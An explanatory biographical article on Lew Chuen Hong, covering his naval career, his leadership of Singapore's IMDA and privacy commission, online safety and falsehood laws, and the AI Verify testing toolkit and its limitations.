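# Lew Chuen Hong: his career and his part in Singapore's AI governance

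## Education, naval service and appointment to IMDA

Lew Chuen Hong is a former Singaporean public official who commanded the Republic of Singapore Navy from 2017 to 2020. On 20 June 2020 he became chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency that both promotes and regulates the country's telecoms, technology and media industries. He held the post until Ng Cher Pong succeeded him on 1 November 2025. He also served as Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator, which is part of IMDA.

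His role in AI governance comes from that job. While he led IMDA, it launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit for checking an AI system against governance principles, and later began work on testing generative AI, which produces text and images. IMDA's parent ministry, renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in 2024, credited him with "pioneering AI Governance" in *New Chief Executive Appointments in the Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2025), the notice that named his successor. Such notices tend to credit the head of an organisation with whatever it did, so this is weak evidence of his own part. His earlier career and the legal limits of his post give a better idea of what he could have contributed.

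Lew became chief executive of IMDA on 20 June 2020. The Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), now MDDI, had announced the appointment five days earlier in *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020), and it repeated the start date in 2025. Some accounts wrongly place the appointment around 2021.

### Stanford and the navy

Lew joined the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) in 1995 and won the SAF Overseas Scholarship, which sends future officers to universities abroad. All his degrees are from Stanford. He took a bachelor's degree in biology with a minor in economics, then a master's in biology. The field of the master's was neuroscience, according to *Chuen Hong Lew*, his profile at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He later returned for a master's in management as a Sloan Fellow at the business school.

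The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) notice *Change in Chief of Navy* (2017) gives the fullest list of his military posts. He commanded RSS Vengeance, a missile corvette (a small warship), and was deputy commander of the Maritime Security Task Force. It next lists two staff jobs, as head of the Joint Manpower Department and then of the Joint Plans and Transformation Department, which handle personnel and long-range planning for the armed forces as a whole. He then became Fleet Commander and, in August 2016, Chief of Staff of the Naval Staff.

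Few of Lew's earlier posts have public dates. Pioneer's *New Fleet Commander Takes Over* (2012) reports that another officer became Fleet Commander in August 2012, so Lew must have held the post at some point between then and August 2016. At some point after the 2003 Iraq war, he also served in Singapore's naval deployment to the North Arabian Gulf, which supported Iraq's reconstruction, and received the SAF's Overseas Service Medal for it.

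MINDEF named him Chief of Navy at the age of 40, and he took up the post a few weeks later, on 16 June 2017. He handed over to Aaron Beng on 23 March 2020, by which time he had served for 25 years. MINDEF's *Change in Chief of Navy* (2020) describes his three years in the post. He led the inter-agency group that handles maritime threats such as terrorism, and oversaw security at sea during the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. He started the project to replace the Victory-class corvettes, which included his own ship, Vengeance. As co-chairman of a working group of defence officials from 18 countries, he led the adoption of a common code for warships that meet unexpectedly at sea. This work on the code is probably the closest in his naval record to IMDA's later international standard-setting on AI.

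In the same notice, MINDEF listed the commissioning of all eight Independence-class patrol vessels among the changes Lew drove as Chief of Navy. But the prime minister had commissioned the first of them on 5 May 2017, as MINDEF recorded at the time, six weeks before Lew took command. His predecessor, Lai Chung Han, was also in charge when Singapore signed the contract for two of the four submarines on Lew's list. The phrase "under his leadership" can therefore include work that someone else began, though the tribute is not false, since ships take many years to build and Lew was Chief of Staff in 2017.

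### Research policy at the trade ministry

Lew's closest earlier work to technology policy was a civilian post in the middle of his naval career. *Mr. Lew Chuen Hong*, an official biography at the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, dates his secondment to the Ministry of Trade and Industry to 2008. He was Director of its Research and Enterprise Division. According to the biography, he championed policies to help local companies grow and led a review of Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2015, the government's plan for investing in research and a knowledge-based economy. MCI described the job more broadly, as overseeing the development of entrepreneurship and of the country's research and development system.

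Lew's work at the trade ministry was relevant preparation for half of the IMDA job. He had funded research and helped young companies there, and IMDA does both. The official accounts of his time at the ministry include no regulatory work and no work on AI. At some point, however, he sat on the board of the Maritime and Port Authority, which regulates Singapore's port and promotes its shipping industry, a mix of tasks much like IMDA's. His other past board seats included ST Engineering, a defence and technology company, and the Duke-NUS medical school.

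### From the navy to IMDA

Lew gave up command of the navy on 23 March 2020, joined IMDA in May as deputy chief executive for development, and became chief executive on 20 June. On the same day he became Commissioner of the privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), as it announced in *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020).

He replaced Tan Kiat How, who had run IMDA since January 2017 and is now a senior minister of state in the ministry that oversees it. MCI's announcement said Lew was to "build on ongoing efforts to strengthen IMDA" and its partnerships with industry and the community. It mentions AI only once, in describing Tan's work, because the PDPC had developed Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework under him. It quotes the ministry's permanent secretary, Yong Ying-I, welcoming Lew, but does not quote Lew.

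Lew's move from the navy to telecoms and media had a close precedent. Ronnie Tay was Chief of Navy from April 2003 to August 2007. In September 2007 the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), IMDA's predecessor on the telecoms and technology side, announced him as its next chief executive, and he started on 19 November, according to IDA (2007). He replaced Chan Yeng Kit, who later became permanent secretary for defence. Chan held that post when he became the first chairman of IMDA's board, as reported in Marketing-Interactive's *MCI appoints leaders for IMDA and GovTech*.

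One earlier admiral is weak evidence of a general practice, but the explanatory notes to the Parliament of Singapore's *Public Sector (Governance) Bill* (2017) state that placing a public officer on secondment as chief executive of a state agency "is common practice today". The official wording is also standard. MINDEF attributed both changes of navy chief, in 2017 and 2020, to a "continuing process of leadership renewal", and MCI used the same phrase for the change at IMDA. The appointment therefore looks like the ordinary rotation of a senior officer with management experience and some background in research policy, and is little evidence of what the government wanted done on AI.

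### What IMDA is

The government formed IMDA in 2016 by merging the Infocomm Development Authority, which covered telecoms and information technology, with the Media Development Authority, which covered broadcasting, film and publishing. It did so because the same companies and networks had begun to produce, carry and deliver content of every kind. In *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading*, on a bill to amend IMDA's founding Act, Tan (2026) described the agency as a "single regulator and industry developer" for both sectors. The office that managed the government's own information technology went to a separate body (Conventus Law, 2016), so IMDA deals mainly with companies and the public.

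Section 5 of the Act, quoted in Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*, tasks IMDA with both promoting the industry's efficiency, competitiveness and development and regulating telecoms systems and media services. Its other functions include advising the government, representing Singapore abroad, promoting research and development, and promoting self-regulation by industry "where suitable". The section doesn't list AI separately, but these general functions allowed IMDA to write AI guidance, build testing software and recruit companies to try it without a new law. IMDA could not have fined a company for ignoring the guidance, which probably partly explains why its AI work under Lew took a voluntary form.

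The old question of whether one agency should both develop an industry and regulate it came up when Parliament debated the merger. A member for the opposition Workers' Party (2016) supported the bill and wanted light regulation, but said that how IMDA carried out its two functions would "depend on the members it appoints", meaning its board members. The member asked for publishers, film-makers and online journalists to have seats on the board. Official accounts treat the combination as a strength. The ITU biography, from Lew's time in office, describes IMDA as economic developer, regulator and "social leveller", the last referring to its work to get poorer and older people online. The Stanford HAI profile, written after he left, lists five roles. One of the new ones is "policy maker", which includes AI governance and is separate from the agency's role as a regulator.

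Data protection is the part of IMDA's work with the clearest legal force. Section 5 of the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), the privacy law for private organisations, designates IMDA itself as the PDPC and makes it responsible for administering the Act, so the commission is not a separate organisation with its own board (LawPlayer, *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 5*). The Commissioner is a distinct office under the same Act, and Lew held it while he was chief executive. Section 4 exempts every "public agency" from the Act's main duties, and the term covers ministries, departments and the statutory bodies the minister specifies (Singapore Statutes Online, *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, 2012). As Commissioner, Lew therefore oversaw how companies and other private organisations handled personal data, while the state's handling of it was largely outside his authority.

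### Who decides

IMDA's chief executive works under a board and a minister. The minister appoints every member of the board and may give IMDA directions on how it performs its functions. The power to give directions now comes from the Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018, which began as a 2017 bill. Under clause 11 of the bill, a direction may not conflict with any written law, and it does not bind an agency where it would impede a function that the law makes independent. A minister also may not use a direction to demand a particular result for a particular person, a rule meant to ensure that the public sector "does not become politicised", in the drafters' words. For example, a minister could tell IMDA to give more attention to AI, but could not use this power to order it to penalise or spare a named company.

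Other Acts reserve certain decisions for the minister. Anyone who wants to become a substantial shareholder in a broadcasting or newspaper company, with 5 per cent of the votes, needs the minister's approval first, while IMDA oversees competition and consumer protection in the same industry. The 2026 bill, which came after Lew's term, keeps to this division. IMDA would rule on purchases of 30 per cent or more of the main media companies, but only the minister could order a company to separate its businesses, because Tan thought a decision "of this gravity" belonged at that level. Changes to the Acts go through Parliament, where the ministry's political office-holders introduce the bills.

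The permanent secretary is the civil servant who heads the ministry's staff. The powers of direction in the 2017 bill belong to ministers, so a permanent secretary influences IMDA by advising the minister and dealing with the agency day to day.

The board sets the agency's policy. Its first chairman, Chan, served with 18 other members, 17 of whom had sat on the boards of the two merged agencies. The chief executive may be a member but not chairman or deputy chairman, according to a section of the Act quoted by Legal Wires. Russell Tham was chairman when Lew left in 2025.

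As chief executive, Lew was responsible for running the agency. Clause 14 of the Parliament of Singapore bill makes a chief executive answerable to the agency for managing its affairs in line with the board's policy and the minister's directions, and for working with other agencies towards the government's overall goals. The board appoints and removes the chief executive, but either decision needs the minister's prior approval and the agreement of the Public Service Commission, an independent body under the constitution. Lew therefore could not change the privacy law, nor could he set IMDA's policy against the wishes of the board or the minister. He could decide how staff carried out that policy, speak for the agency, and make proposals. The law specifies who must approve a policy but not who may first suggest it, and a chief executive with the agency's specialists working for him is well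 placed to do so.

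## Data protection and online content under Lew

Lew was chief executive of IMDA until November 2025, and much of the agency's work under him did not involve AI. He was also Singapore's privacy commissioner, and IMDA supervised social media companies and sent out the government's orders against online falsehoods. Unlike his work on AI, this work involved enforcing laws.

Lew described how he saw the job in an interview with the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, just over six months after he started, around the beginning of 2021. He wanted to be an "innovative regulator", which he said was "not an oxymoron". He said such a regulator supplies tools and frameworks as well as legal rules, and teaches the public how companies can use data responsibly. His reasoning was largely economic. If people trust that safeguards exist, companies can use more of their data, and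 Singapore can "drive the economy forward" with it. In the parts of the interview that the IAPP published, he said little about protecting privacy for its own sake.

Lew also told the IAPP that his aim was "actually not to have enforcement outcomes". He argued that by the time a regulator punishes a company for a breach, the data is gone and customers have lost trust. Parliament had just approved higher penalties, which he defended as "a very strong signal", but he wanted them to work mainly as a threat while the PDPC published guides to help companies avoid breaches.

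The PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Enforcement of the Data Protection Provisions* (2016) take a similar approach. When someone complains about a company, the commission generally prefers to help the two sides settle before it uses its powers of investigation. It may still investigate after a settlement, for example if the company's conduct affects other people. The PDPC revised the guidelines twice under Lew, in February 2021 and October 2022, but the preference may well predate his term, since the guidelines date from 2016.

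### The 2020 privacy amendments

Singapore's Parliament passed the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020* on 2 November 2020, a little over four months after Lew became Commissioner. Before then, the PDPA required a company to get a person's consent before using their data, with some exceptions. The amendments kept consent but added several alternatives.

One alternative to express consent is "deemed consent by notification". A company tells its customers about a new use of their data, gives them a reasonable period to opt out, and treats silence as agreement. Iswaran (2020), in *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading*, gave the example of a bank that wants to identify customers by their voices. Another alternative, the "legitimate interests" exception, needs no opt-out period. A company could use it to look for fraud in a payment system if the benefit outweighs any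 harm to the individuals. Other exceptions allow companies to use data to improve their products and for research. The PDPC later issued guidance on personal data in AI systems.

In return, a company must assess the likely harm to individuals and take reasonable steps to reduce it before using either of the first two routes. It must also disclose when it relies on legitimate interests, and cannot use that exception to send marketing messages. Lew told the IAPP that the change moved away from a "consumer-consent-based approach" and made companies accountable for their actions. The weakness is that companies make these assessments themselves and their customers may never notice a bad one, so the new approach depends heavily on what happens when something goes wrong.

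Since 1 February 2021, a company with reason to believe it has suffered a data breach has had to assess it promptly. If the breach is large, or likely to cause someone significant harm, the company must notify the PDPC within three calendar days of completing the assessment. If significant harm is likely, it must usually tell the people affected as well.

The maximum penalty for an organisation used to be S$1 million. It is now 10 per cent of annual turnover in Singapore for organisations whose turnover there exceeds S$10 million, and remains S$1 million for the rest. A company with a turnover of S$500 million worldwide, including S$50 million in Singapore, faces a maximum of S$5 million because foreign sales do not count. A company with a turnover of S$8 million in Singapore faces a maximum of S$1 million, even though 10 per cent of its turnover would be only S$800,000. In setting a penalty,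 the PDPC must consider factors such as the gravity of the breach and what the organisation did to limit the damage. The higher maximum applies only to contraventions from 1 October 2022. Iswaran's successor, Josephine Teo, announced that date in Parliament in March 2022, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2022).

Lew's part in the PDPA amendments is hard to determine. When he left, MDDI said that he "drove amendments" to the Act to enable better use of data. But the IAPP reported that the amendments were already under way when he arrived, and the dates support this. The Star's *Proposed changes to Singapore's data protection law seek stiffer penalties* (2020) described the 10 per cent penalty on 14 May 2020, five weeks before he became Commissioner. Iswaran traced other parts of the bill to a government committee's report of November 2019. Lew led the PDPC during the last months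 before the vote and for the five years in which it put the Act into practice. As its head, he can fairly claim credit for that work, but neither Iswaran nor MDDI named a provision that he added.

### TraceTogether

TraceTogether was the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing system. A phone app or small token used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby, and deleted the encrypted record after 25 days. On 8 June 2020, twelve days before Lew became chief executive, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data would be "purely for contact tracing, period". The quotation comes from MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*.

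The promise was wrong. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan (2021), a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), which lets them order anyone to produce data. The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." He argued that the police should keep the power for very serious cases, and pointed out that it already covered phone and bank records.

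On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised a law to limit police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). Parliament debated the bill on 2 February. Balakrishnan took "full responsibility" for the mistake (TODAY, *TraceTogether data use*, 2021). Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party said that several ministers had given "blanket assurances" since at least mid-2020, and that the government could have avoided the row by being clear from the start (Lim, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, 2021).

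The PDPA did not protect users in this case because it exempts public agencies. The 2020 amendments kept that exemption, although they extended the Act to private contractors working for the government. Under a separate law, the Public Sector (Governance) Act, officials who misuse the data can be fined up to S$5,000, jailed for up to two years, or both. As Commissioner, Lew could not have used the PDPA to stop the police from getting the data or to penalise the government for breaking its promise.

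It is rather odd, then, that Lew told the IAPP that the PDPC had a "reservoir of trust" with the population, which had helped the contact-tracing schemes to succeed. Balakrishnan put participation in TraceTogether at 78 per cent, but residents had signed up while the earlier promise stood, and the rate does not show why they did so. Any trust involved was probably in the government or its health authorities more than in a privacy regulator with little authority over them. The ministers' statements of January 2021 mention neither Lew nor the PDPC, and nothing in them suggests that he was involved in the original promise.

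### The online safety code

In November 2022 Parliament gave IMDA the power to issue binding codes to large online services. IMDA's *Code of Practice for Online Safety* took effect on 18 July 2023. IMDA applied it to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone, a Singaporean forum. MDDI later credited the social media codes to IMDA without naming Lew.

The code covers sexual and violent content, suicide and self-harm, cyberbullying, dangers to public health, and vice and organised crime. It sets outcomes and mostly leaves the methods to the companies. Each service must publish rules on harmful content, moderate that content, and proactively search for child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Children's accounts must have stricter default settings, unless the service bars children. When a user reports a post, the service must act in good time and tell the user what it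 decided. It must also give IMDA an annual safety report for publication.

IMDA tested the services itself as well as using the companies' reports. For its *Online Safety Assessment Report 2024* (2025), published on 17 February 2025, it set up test accounts, including children's accounts, and used ordinary reporting tools to flag over 1,000 posts that broke the services' own rules. The table gives the results of this round and the next, which IMDA published in its *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025* on 31 March 2026 (Abu Hassan, 2026), five months after Lew had left.

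| Service | Share of reported posts acted on, 2024 report | Average time to act, 2024 report | Share of reported posts acted on, 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 53% | 9 days | 81% |
| HardwareZone | 89% | 3 days | 93% |
| Instagram | 2% | 7 days | 54% |
| TikTok | 39% | 5 days | 25% |
| X | 54% | 10 days | 74% |
| YouTube | 46% | 5 days | 68% |

When IMDA contacted the services directly about the posts they had left up, the services removed them all. Some of the companies' own figures were much better than IMDA's. HardwareZone, for example, reported an average response time of 21 hours, while IMDA measured three days.

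Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replied that its systems deal first with the most dangerous and fastest-spreading posts, and that IMDA's test might not have taken this into account. That could explain slow responses, but it less convincingly explains why a service acted on only 2 per cent of valid reports. The exact percentages call for some caution because IMDA sampled only 35 to 365 posts per service, using whatever harmful content it could find.

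In the first report, X had the lowest overall rating, at 2.5 out of five, and TikTok had the highest, at four, according to China Daily (2025). Users of children's accounts on X could find hardcore pornography with simple search terms. X had reported removing six pieces of child sexual abuse material originating from Singapore, but IMDA found considerably more in the same period.

IMDA responded by publishing the results and requiring the services to explain how they would improve, which was close to the approach Lew had described four years earlier. This seems to have improved the handling of user reports, as every service except TikTok did better the next year. But it did not work for child sexual abuse material on X, where the cases IMDA detected rose from 33 to 73. IMDA also found 17 cases of terrorist content on TikTok. It sent X and TikTok letters of caution and put them under closer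 supervision.

### The POFMA Office

IMDA's annual report for 2024/25, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, also lists Lew as Executive Director of the POFMA Office, a post his official biographies tend to leave out. The office administers the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) of 2019, under which ministers can order corrections or removals of online statements. According to its *About us* page, the office is part of IMDA, issues directions "upon the instruction of Ministers" and enforces them.

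Ministers make the decisions. MDDI told Parliament that a minister may order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. The author must then post a notice that the statement is false, or a link to the facts, but can leave the original up. The POFMA Office's *Tabulation of POFMA cases and actions* lists 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023, 21 of them about COVID-19.

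Critics mainly object that a politician decides what is false. "Any minister can simply decide it's false," the historian Thum Ping Tjin said in the International Press Institute's *Singapore passes Orwellian fake news law*. The article also warned that the long appeals process would deter journalists from challenging orders. Human Rights Watch's *Singapore Drop All Criminal Charges Against Government Critic and Repeal Repressive* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and two other groups, accuses the government of using the law selectively against critics, independent media and opposition figures, and calls for its repeal.

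In reply to a Voice of America article, the Ministry of Law said that the High Court decides whether a statement is true and that POFMA's powers are narrower than those in older laws. Government spokespeople quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* said that a correction lets readers compare the statement with the facts. A correction is milder than a takedown, but the right of appeal helps only people willing to go to court after a minister has acted against them, and a ruling on whether one statement is true does not settle whether ministers choose their targets fairly.

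Lew shared responsibility for how the law worked in practice because his office carried out those decisions, but he did not make them or decide what was false.

### Infrastructure, skills and media

The rest of IMDA's work was mostly economic development. In 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts of new data centre capacity, an increase of more than a third, and began upgrading the national broadband network to 10 gigabits per second. By the 2024/25 annual report, its training programme for technology workers had reached 340,000 people since 2016, four years before Lew arrived. IMDA also supported local film and television, including *Emerald Hill*, a drama that spent four weeks in Netflix's top ten in Singapore and Malaysia. The annual report calls the agency's staff "Architects of Singapore's Digital Future" and the country a "global digital metropolis". Lew had used both images in his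 IAPP interview, comparing himself to an architect "blueprinting" a digital metropolis.

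## AI Verify and the argument for testing AI

Singapore already had written guidance on AI when Lew Chuen Hong became chief executive of IMDA in June 2020. IMDA and the PDPC had issued the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition on 21 January 2020, both under his predecessor, Tan Kiat How.

According to Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the framework's first principle is that organisations using AI to make decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair. The second is that human well-being and safety should be primary considerations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an independent explainer, describes how the framework turns these principles into advice on internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication. For example, a company deciding how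 closely staff should supervise an AI system considers how likely and how severe any harm would be. The advice is for private companies that deploy AI, while government agencies follow internal guidelines.

The PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*, a self-assessment guide, came out with the second edition. In its foreword, Tan wrote that Singapore was at the start of a long journey "with many more questions than answers". One gap was that a company could work through the guide's checklist and find its procedures sound without anyone testing how its model treated people.

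The Future of Privacy Forum links the next step partly to Europe, where the European Commission published plans for a binding AI law in February 2020. The PDPC kept its voluntary approach but expected closer oversight of AI and more demand for proof that systems were trustworthy. Singapore was also too small to set the world's rules, so it had reason to build something companies could use under other countries' rules.

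### How AI Verify works

Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for IMDA, announced AI Verify at Davos on 25 May 2022, nearly two years into Lew's term. A company could run this pilot version on its own computers without giving anyone else its model or data. The user supplies the model, test cases and the correct answers.

The first version worked mainly on supervised learning models. A developer trains such a model on examples labelled with the right answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and the model learns to predict the answer for new cases.

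The software tests three properties of such a model:

- **Fairness:** whether its results differ between groups, such as men and women, that the company has identified as sensitive.
- **Explainability:** how much each input, such as income, contributed to the model's output.
- **Robustness:** whether the model still performs as expected when it receives unusual input.

IMDA's toolkit runs these tests with open-source programs that were already in wide use, including SHAP for explainability and Fairlearn for fairness.

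The other half of AI Verify is process checks, in which the company shows documents such as a risk assessment or a policy on human oversight. At launch these checks covered eight principles, according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an OECD article that puts Singapore's case for the tool. By late 2023 there were more than 80 checks covering 11 principles, according to IMDA's slides in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*. AI Verify then produces a report with the test results and a checklist of which documents exist. The checklist can show that a company wrote a risk assessment, but it is little evidence of whether the assessment was any good.

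In a hypothetical case, a bank uses AI Verify to test a loan model's fairness to two groups, each with 100 qualified applicants (people who would repay). The model approves 80 in the first group and 60 in the second. AI Verify can report the gap of 20 percentage points, but not whether it is acceptable. IMDA's framework has a place for thresholds that define an acceptable gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA set none in the first version because AI and the methods of testing it were changing so fast.

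The choice of measure also affects the result. Suppose each group has another 100 applicants who are unqualified, and the model wrongly approves 20 of them in the first group and 15 in the second. It has then approved 100 people in the first group, 80 of them qualified, and 75 in the second, 60 of them qualified. In both groups, 80 per cent of those approved are qualified, so a bank that defined fairness as equally reliable approvals would find no gap, even though qualified people in the second group are twice as likely to be turned down. The company chooses the measure, though AI Verify guides users through the choice and includes a process check on whether they have documented a strategy behind it.

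### The Foundation and the generative AI paper

On 7 June 2023 Teo launched the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body that IMDA set up to develop the tool with outside companies and researchers. ChatGPT had come out since the Davos announcement, and she joked in the *Transcript of Speech by Minister for Communications and Information Mrs Josephine Teo* (2023) that a year earlier people might have thought ChatGPT was a dating app.

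IMDA made the code open source so that anyone could inspect it, use it and add tests. Its announcement, republished by Microsoft as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI*, lists seven premier members who set the tool's direction: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. IMDA brought companies in because it needed their expertise, but this also gives companies that sell AI a say in how AI is tested. The open code offers some protection, since outsiders can see what the tests do and write tougher ones.

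On the same day, IMDA and Aicadium published a discussion paper on generative AI. It identified six risks:

- mistakes, including "hallucinations", in which a model makes things up
- loss of privacy and confidentiality
- disinformation, toxic content and cyber threats
- copyright disputes
- bias
- AI that does not follow human values

The paper proposed building on the existing framework's principles, with additions such as shared responsibility between companies, disclosure standards and third-party testing. It also raised the longer-term problem of controlling AI that surpasses people in some abilities. According to IMDA's summary, Singapore did not intend to introduce a general AI law at the time.

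### Lew's speech of July 2023

Six weeks later, on 19 July, Lew explained the approach to privacy professionals and regulators in Lew (2023), *Opening remarks for PDPC Commissioner at IAPP Asia Privacy Forum*. He started with the economic value of data. "I think data is more like new capital," he said, because it creates more value the more people share and reuse it. He rejected the common comparison with oil, which is used up. Sharing data depends on trust, and he described regulators' role as providing "guardrails for that trust".

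He had made the same economic case to the IAPP. The comparison with capital leaves out that much of this data is about particular people, who may face new risks each time a company passes it on.

Lew then turned to three concerns: generative AI, the movement of data between countries, and harm to children online. On generative AI, he mentioned legal research that cited non-existent court cases, and deepfakes used in scams. He also said that Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT "in May", but the authority issued its order at the end of March 2023, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of April. The error does not affect his point, which was that regulators were struggling with the huge amounts of personal data used in training.

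He contrasted the EU's planned AI Act with the guidance that Japan and the UK preferred, and said Singapore had chosen "a balanced approach" to protecting data and encouraging innovation. The government had used the phrase a year earlier, when Teo called for a balanced approach to regulating AI in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* (2022).

Lew admitted in the speech that "the science for AI testing still lags behind AI developments," and gave this as the reason for making AI Verify open source and setting up the Foundation. More developers could then work on the problem than IMDA could employ. This is a sensible way to get more and better tests, but it does less to settle what counts as a good result, which is partly a question of values.

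Lew drew three issues from the discussion paper:

- **Accountability:** how to divide responsibility between the company that develops a model and the businesses that build services on it.
- **Evaluation:** how to measure the performance of a generative model.
- **Training data:** what data developers may use to train one.

Lew said the PDPC was considering whether to issue further guidance on training data under the PDPA, because generative models can memorise personal details and later repeat them.

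The day before the speech, the minister had announced a public consultation on draft guidelines for using personal data in AI that makes recommendations or decisions. Lew said the guidelines would clarify how the PDPA's core principles applied to "traditional" AI, before the PDPC dealt with generative AI. The PDPA already applied to personal data used in both kinds of AI.

The rest of the speech was about privacy more broadly. Lew said that 137 countries now had data protection laws based on similar principles. But there was no simple, globally accepted standard for transferring data, he said, which was especially hard on small companies. He supported standard contract terms within the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and an international certification scheme for data transfers. He also announced a consultation on how businesses should protect children's data, and a search for ways to estimate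 a user's age, such as facial analysis, without giving up privacy.

### The case for testing before legislating

The best argument for voluntary testing appears in IMDA's summary of the discussion paper, which says that tools and standards must be ready before regulation can work, and that most were still under development in 2023. In the loan example, if Parliament had required lenders to use fair models, a regulator would have had to choose between two reasonable measures of fairness that give opposite answers. Voluntary trials let the regulator find out which measures are useful before it fines anyone for failing one.

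In November 2023, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, similarly said that the government knew no more about AI than the industry did and had to gain experience with it to regulate it well (Goh, 2023, *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience, understand pitfalls*).

Singapore had no AI law, but companies still had to follow the PDPA and the rules for their industries. The discussion paper suggested updating existing laws where necessary. In an August 2024 article, *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, Yeong, the head of the Singapore Academy of Law, wrote that the country was ready to pass new laws if it needed them and was building up its ability to assess AI in the meantime.

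Lew gave his own version of the argument in July 2025 at AI for Good, a UN conference, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *How to make AI governance fit for purpose?* (2025). He said the goal was trust rather than regulation for its own sake. When a moderator described Singapore's approach as light-touch, he replied that "light touch actually requires extremely heavy lifting", by which he meant research, practical testing with companies and work on international standards, as well as laws. He said IMDA had learned from building its own AI models that testing was "not so simple", and that it issued practical guidelines early because it did not want "to let perfect get in the way of good".

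Lew spoke repeatedly about speed. At a forum in Singapore in December 2024, he compared the history of AI to "punctuated equilibrium", the idea in evolutionary biology that bursts of rapid change interrupt long stable periods. His biology degrees may explain the comparison. Koh, Norhashim and colleagues, in *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*, summarise him as saying that governance should evolve alongside innovation and move from principles to action. In 2025 he used the Latin motto *festina lente*, or "make haste slowly", to argue for acting fast but not on impulse. He also worried about workers, and asked how they could learn new skills faster than the algorithms improved.

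The pace of change is also the main problem with his argument. Lew told the 2025 audience that the frontier would look very different in six months. If so, the science of testing may never catch up, and a government that waits for it could wait indefinitely. Lew did not say in either the 2023 speech or the 2025 discussion how good the tests would have to be before binding rules made sense.

### Objections to AI Verify

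Without a pass mark, an AI Verify report is hard to interpret. MCI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) presented AI Verify as a way to demonstrate responsible AI in "an objective and verifiable manner". The results are objective in the narrow sense that a second tester with the same model, data and measure should get much the same number, but the company chooses the measure and the benchmark. Teo said in 2022 that users could help to develop benchmarks for acceptable results as more of them adopted the tool. In late 2023 IMDA still said in its slides that AI Verify did not define "pass/fail" or certify anything.

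Another problem with self-assessment is that a company can test its best system and keep a bad report to itself. The OECD article calls voluntary self-assessment only "a start" and describes a later stage with independent testers and certification bodies. Its practical reason for self-assessment is that companies keep control of confidential models and data. Outsiders can also use the open-source version if a company gives them access. In IMDA's tests, some social media services did far worse than in their own figures, which suggests how much outside testing matters.

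AI Verify could not test generative AI at launch, and Tech for Good Institute's *AI Verify Foundation* still listed this as a limitation after the Foundation opened in 2023. IMDA replied that its principles also applied to generative AI and that the Foundation would extend the tool. IMDA later built a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, and by 2025 the AI Verify framework also covered generative AI risks, according to a release on PR Newswire. IMDA has largely addressed this limitation, though it took about three years to update the framework.

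AI Verify also does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias, as the launch announcement said. No set of tests could guarantee that. The greater risk is that, because of the name, customers will take an AI Verify report as official approval.

The tool's effect depends on how many companies used it and what they changed as a result. Ten companies had tested the first version or commented on it by the launch, more than 50 showed interest in the pilot, and the Foundation had over 100 members by November 2023. These figures show that the industry was interested, but not how many AI systems companies tested or whether anyone fixed or withdrew a model because of a bad result.

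### Who built AI Verify

The most direct credit goes to Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive at IMDA who had spent more than 20 years in research and development. Her official biography, published by the Singapore International Cyber Week conference, says that she "developed the A.I. Verify toolkit" and Project Moonshot. The same sentence credits her with several large national programmes, so "developed" probably means that she led the work rather than wrote the software. She also chairs the Foundation.

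Many others contributed to AI Verify. Outside programmers wrote the testing libraries, a government advisory council on the ethical use of AI gave guidance, and the ten companies tried the early version or gave feedback. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* called the tool the result of "close collaboration with global industry partners". Teo announced both AI Verify and the Foundation. The 2022 launch release quotes her and Chia Song Hwee, a Temasek executive on the advisory council, but not Lew.

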